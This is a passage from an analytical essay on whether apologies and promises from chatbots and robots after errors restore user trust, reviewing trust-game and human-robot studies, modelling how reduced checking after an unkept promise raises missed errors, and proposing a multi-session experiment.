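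These figures describe a promise that the partner kept. Half of the participants had also received false promises, in messages before each of the first two rounds offering to return $12. The second message raised passing in round 2 by 35 points, even though the first had proved false. A true promise before round 3 raised passing by only about 7 points among people who had already heard the two false ones. Participants who heard the two false promises and no later message remained less trusting however well the partner behaved, with an estimated long-term loss of 37 points.

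A chatbot that says "I'll be more careful next time" after every error could follow the same course, with users believing the promise once or twice and then ignoring it. The effect on trust would probably be smaller than the 37 points, though, because Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, and a user may attribute a second wrong date to incompetence.

False promises also earned more at first. Averaged over the later messages, a partner who made them would have earned $12.10 a round in rounds 1 and 2, compared with $8.53 for one who stayed silent. In rounds 3 to 6, the partner who made false promises would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48 for the silent one. Anyone judging by the first two rounds alone would have recommended false promises, and raters who compare replies within one session are in a similar position.

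There are two reasons not to dismiss apologies on this evidence. Schweitzer and colleagues note that their apology included no explanation and no offer to return the money. They also collected the data for the apology-only groups later, so they didn't randomly assign participants between those groups and the others. They also point out that in a well-known 2004 experiment about an incorrect tax return, the apology included an assurance that it would not happen again, so some of the benefit that researchers credited to apologies may have come from promises.

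The partner's offence in this game was greed, which the partner could decide to stop. A promise is therefore informative, because the partner is announcing that decision. But a chatbot that counts 30 days in March can't fix the error by changing its intentions.

### A robot that picked the wrong box

Robots that make mistakes are closer to this case. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the number on a monitor before approving or rejecting it. There were five groups of 80. In the control group, the robot made no errors. In the other four, it picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts and responded to each error with an apology, a denial, a promise or silence, depending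 on the group. Participants rated their trust before and after each error.

Participants had also rated beforehand how much of a mind the robot seemed to have. One scale covered conscious experience, such as the capacity for fear or joy, and the other covered intentional agency, such as the capacity to plan. The researchers expected all the repairs to work better on people who saw more of a mind in the robot. The table shows how much more favourably trust changed with each additional point of perceived conscious experience.

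| The robot's response to each error | Change per point | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | 0.44 | below 0.001 |
| "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | 0.32 | below 0.001 |
| "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | −0.01 | 0.91 |

Apologies and denials worked better on people who thought the robot could feel, but promises did not. The effect of this belief differed significantly between apologies and promises (p = 0.01), while the difference between denials and promises narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Whether people thought the robot had intentions made no detectable difference to how well any of the repairs worked. That is surprising for promises, because a promise to do better implies an intention to do so.

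The main analysis estimates how the effect of each repair varied with the robot's apparent mind, so a figure close to zero could mean that the promise helped everyone equally or helped nobody. The separate coefficients for apology (0.05), promise (0.10) and denial (−0.59) apply only to someone who scored zero on both scales. They are also very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the promise of −1.41 to 1.62. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether "I'll do better next time" restored trust on average.

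The result for apologies conflicts with what Ashktorab and colleagues found with chatbots, where people who saw less of a mind were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Those participants chose which reply they preferred, while the warehouse workers rated their trust in a robot, and people may like an apology that doesn't restore their trust. Esterwood and Robert note that designers could make apologies more effective by making robots seem more conscious, but that doing so might be deceptive. Their results suggest that seeming more conscious would not make a robot's promises more effective.

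The robot kept its promise for only two boxes before it failed again. Its error rate was one box in three both before and after the first promise. There was no sign that promises lost their effect faster than the other responses did, since a model that let each repair's effect change from one error to the next did not fit the data significantly better (p = 0.29).

### After the third mistake

In a separate experiment, reported in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested how apologies, denials, explanations and promises affected people's confidence in a robot co-worker after repeated errors. The experiment had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did about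 equally well, and denials did worst.

The researchers divided trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Apologies, explanations and promises all restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but none restored their belief in its ability or integrity. For the tenant, whether the chatbot can calculate dates correctly matters more than whether it means well.

Robert said that the results supported the adage about three strikes, and the release says more generally that these repairs never fully restore people's trust. *Promises and lies* had more hopeful results. When the partner had told no lies, participants regained trust after two bad rounds, whether or not they received a message. But the partner returned $9 every time after those rounds, whereas the robot kept making mistakes. It would be odd if people had fully regained confidence in a robot that had just failed for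 the third time, and their remaining doubt may have been accurate.

In a third experiment, reported in *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a ten-round shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before round 3, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it. In some games Echo exclaimed "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" and in others "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

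In round 4, participants could freeze Echo in return, although another power-up would earn them more points (about 90 on average, compared with 58). More of them retaliated when Echo had gloated than when it had blamed a slip, and more retaliated after a denial than after an apology. A chatbot's miscount is closest to a slip followed by an apology, which should provoke the least retaliation.

But both of Echo's apologies ended with "It won't happen again", and the denials contained no promise. The advantage of apologising could therefore have come from the regret, the admission or the promise. Echo also made its original promise to every participant, so Sebo and colleagues can't separate resentment at the broken promise from resentment at being frozen.

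Few researchers have tested a robot's promise alone. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), found 22 studies, of which 12 tested apologies and only 3 tested promises. One of the three found that a promise repaired trust, another found that it didn't, and in the third the effect depended on timing. In another experiment with three errors, listed by the research portal CPS-VO, promises were the repair whose effect depended most on the person's attitude, so they may reassure some people and annoy others, which an average would hide.

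Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, comparing attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that repairs had a statistically significant effect overall, but that Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best. In the money game, by contrast, the promise accounted for nearly all of the recovery in trust. One plausible reason is that people believe a greedy partner can choose to behave better but doubt that a clumsy robot can.

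### Trust that the chatbot has earned

Almost all of these experiments treat more trust as a success. That makes sense if the robot has improved and people are slow to notice, but if it hasn't improved, restoring their trust is harmful. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that a robot which can't do better may persuade people to trust it when they shouldn't. Trust is restored when a user relies on the system as much as she did before the error, but it is justified only if the system is reliable enough for the way she uses it.

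Suppose the tenant's letting agent asks a chatbot for 100 date calculations a month, and 10% of the answers are wrong. He checks a random half of the answers against a calendar and catches every error among them. After the chatbot apologises for a wrong date and promises to be more careful, he feels reassured and checks only 20 answers a month.

| | Error rate | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
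|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 10% | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| After the promise, no improvement | 10% | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| After the promise, errors halved | 5% | 20 | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, his trust has recovered and a questionnaire would record a successful repair, but he sends out three more wrong dates a month than he used to. The number of errors he misses is the number of answers, times the error rate, times the share he leaves unchecked. The error rate would have to fall from 10% to 6.25% for him to miss no more errors than before.

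If each check takes a minute, he does save 30 minutes a month, but he misses three errors, so he comes out ahead only if he loses less than ten minutes to each one. In that case, he was already checking too much before the promise and could have stopped without it. He has learned nothing from the promise about how often the chatbot is wrong, but he is acting as if he had.

A user who checks fewer answers after a promise is less likely to notice that the chatbot hasn't improved. If he used to check 50 answers a month and find five errors, and now checks 20 and finds two, the chatbot seems to have improved, as promised. The error rate is still 10%, but few people keep track of it.

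Trust can also be too low. If the chatbot began to run every date sum in code and its error rate fell to 1%, the agent would waste most of his 50 checks. An accurate statement about the change would then be useful. In a small example from Schweitzer and colleagues, participants who had heard no lies earned an average of $8.49 a round in rounds 3 to 6 if they received the promise and $7.60 if they received no message. The promise was true, so people who believed it sooner earned more.

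### From robots and games to chatbots

Some of this probably applies to chatbots. The players in the money game knew that the messages cost nothing to send, and they acted on them anyway. Harland and colleagues' review describes users who trusted a system more after it promised to improve and grew frustrated when it didn't. Repeated promises from a chatbot probably also lose force, at least for users who notice the repeated errors.

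Performance is harder to judge in ordinary use than it was in these experiments. In the warehouse, the correct serial number was on a monitor in front of the participant, and in the money game everyone learned what the partner had done, including people who had refused to pass money. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured recovery, because in ordinary life someone who stops dealing with an untrustworthy person never sees him reform. With a chatbot the problem is reversed, because a user who distrusts it will check its answers and learn how good it is, while a user who trusts it may learn nothing until a wrong date causes trouble.

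The robot experiments were also short, with all three warehouse errors falling within a task of ten boxes. A chatbot's "next time" may come days later in a new session, and whether the mistake recurs then depends on the product's memory and on chance. If the chatbot still gets one date sum in ten wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one more error in the next ten sums. A user who checks all ten will soon find out whether the promise held, but a user who asks for only one date a month may go most of a year without a second error and credit the promise.

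It is also unclear whom a user blames for the second error. Participants faced the same robot throughout, but someone who opens a new chat may think of it as the same assistant that made the promise yesterday, or as a new one that promised her nothing. If she thinks of it as new, a broken promise will damage her trust in the chatbot less than the partner's lies damaged trust in the money game, but the promise should also reassure her less to begin with.

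A robot's body may matter too. Esterwood told Hindi that physical presence fundamentally changes how people interact with a machine, and the 2022 review excluded chatbots for a related reason. The size of any effect in the robot studies is therefore a poor guide to its size with chatbots. It is also a poor guide because participants had to finish the game with Echo, whereas an annoyed chatbot user can switch to a rival product.

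### Measuring what users do after a promise

An experiment could resolve most of this by following people over several sessions and recording how often they check the chatbot's answers. Participants might do date calculations with a chatbot on five separate days and earn money for each correct date they submit. To check a date, they would press a button that opens a calendar, which would take perhaps 20 seconds, and the software would log every check. The researchers would set the chatbot's error rate at 10% and make sure each participant discovered one error near the end of the first day.

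As in the proposed test of raters, the replies would differ only in what followed the plain correction: nothing, "Thanks for catching that", "I'm so sorry", "I'll be more careful next time", or the apology and promise together. The comparison with the thanks closely resembles one in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012), which used a trust game between people to compare the effect of what a message said with the effect of merely sending one.

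The cleanest measurement would come at the start of the second day, before any new error. If people's checking rates have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, 140 participants in each group, or about 700 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. After that measurement, the error rate would stay at 10% for half of each group and drop to 2% for the other half. The researchers would ask everyone how much they trusted the chatbot and how many of its next 20 answers they expected to be wrong. Comparing these predictions with the actual error rate would show whether people's trust was accurate as well as whether it was high.

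If people who received the promise checked less on the second day than people who received the thanks, they would have treated the promise as more than a courtesy. The extra wrong dates submitted by those whose chatbot didn't improve would measure the harm. The later days would show how long the effect lasted. People who had caught the chatbot breaking its promise might check more than those who had received only plain corrections, even after its error rate had dropped to 2%. In that case, the developer would have lost some of the trust that the better chatbot deserved because of the promise.
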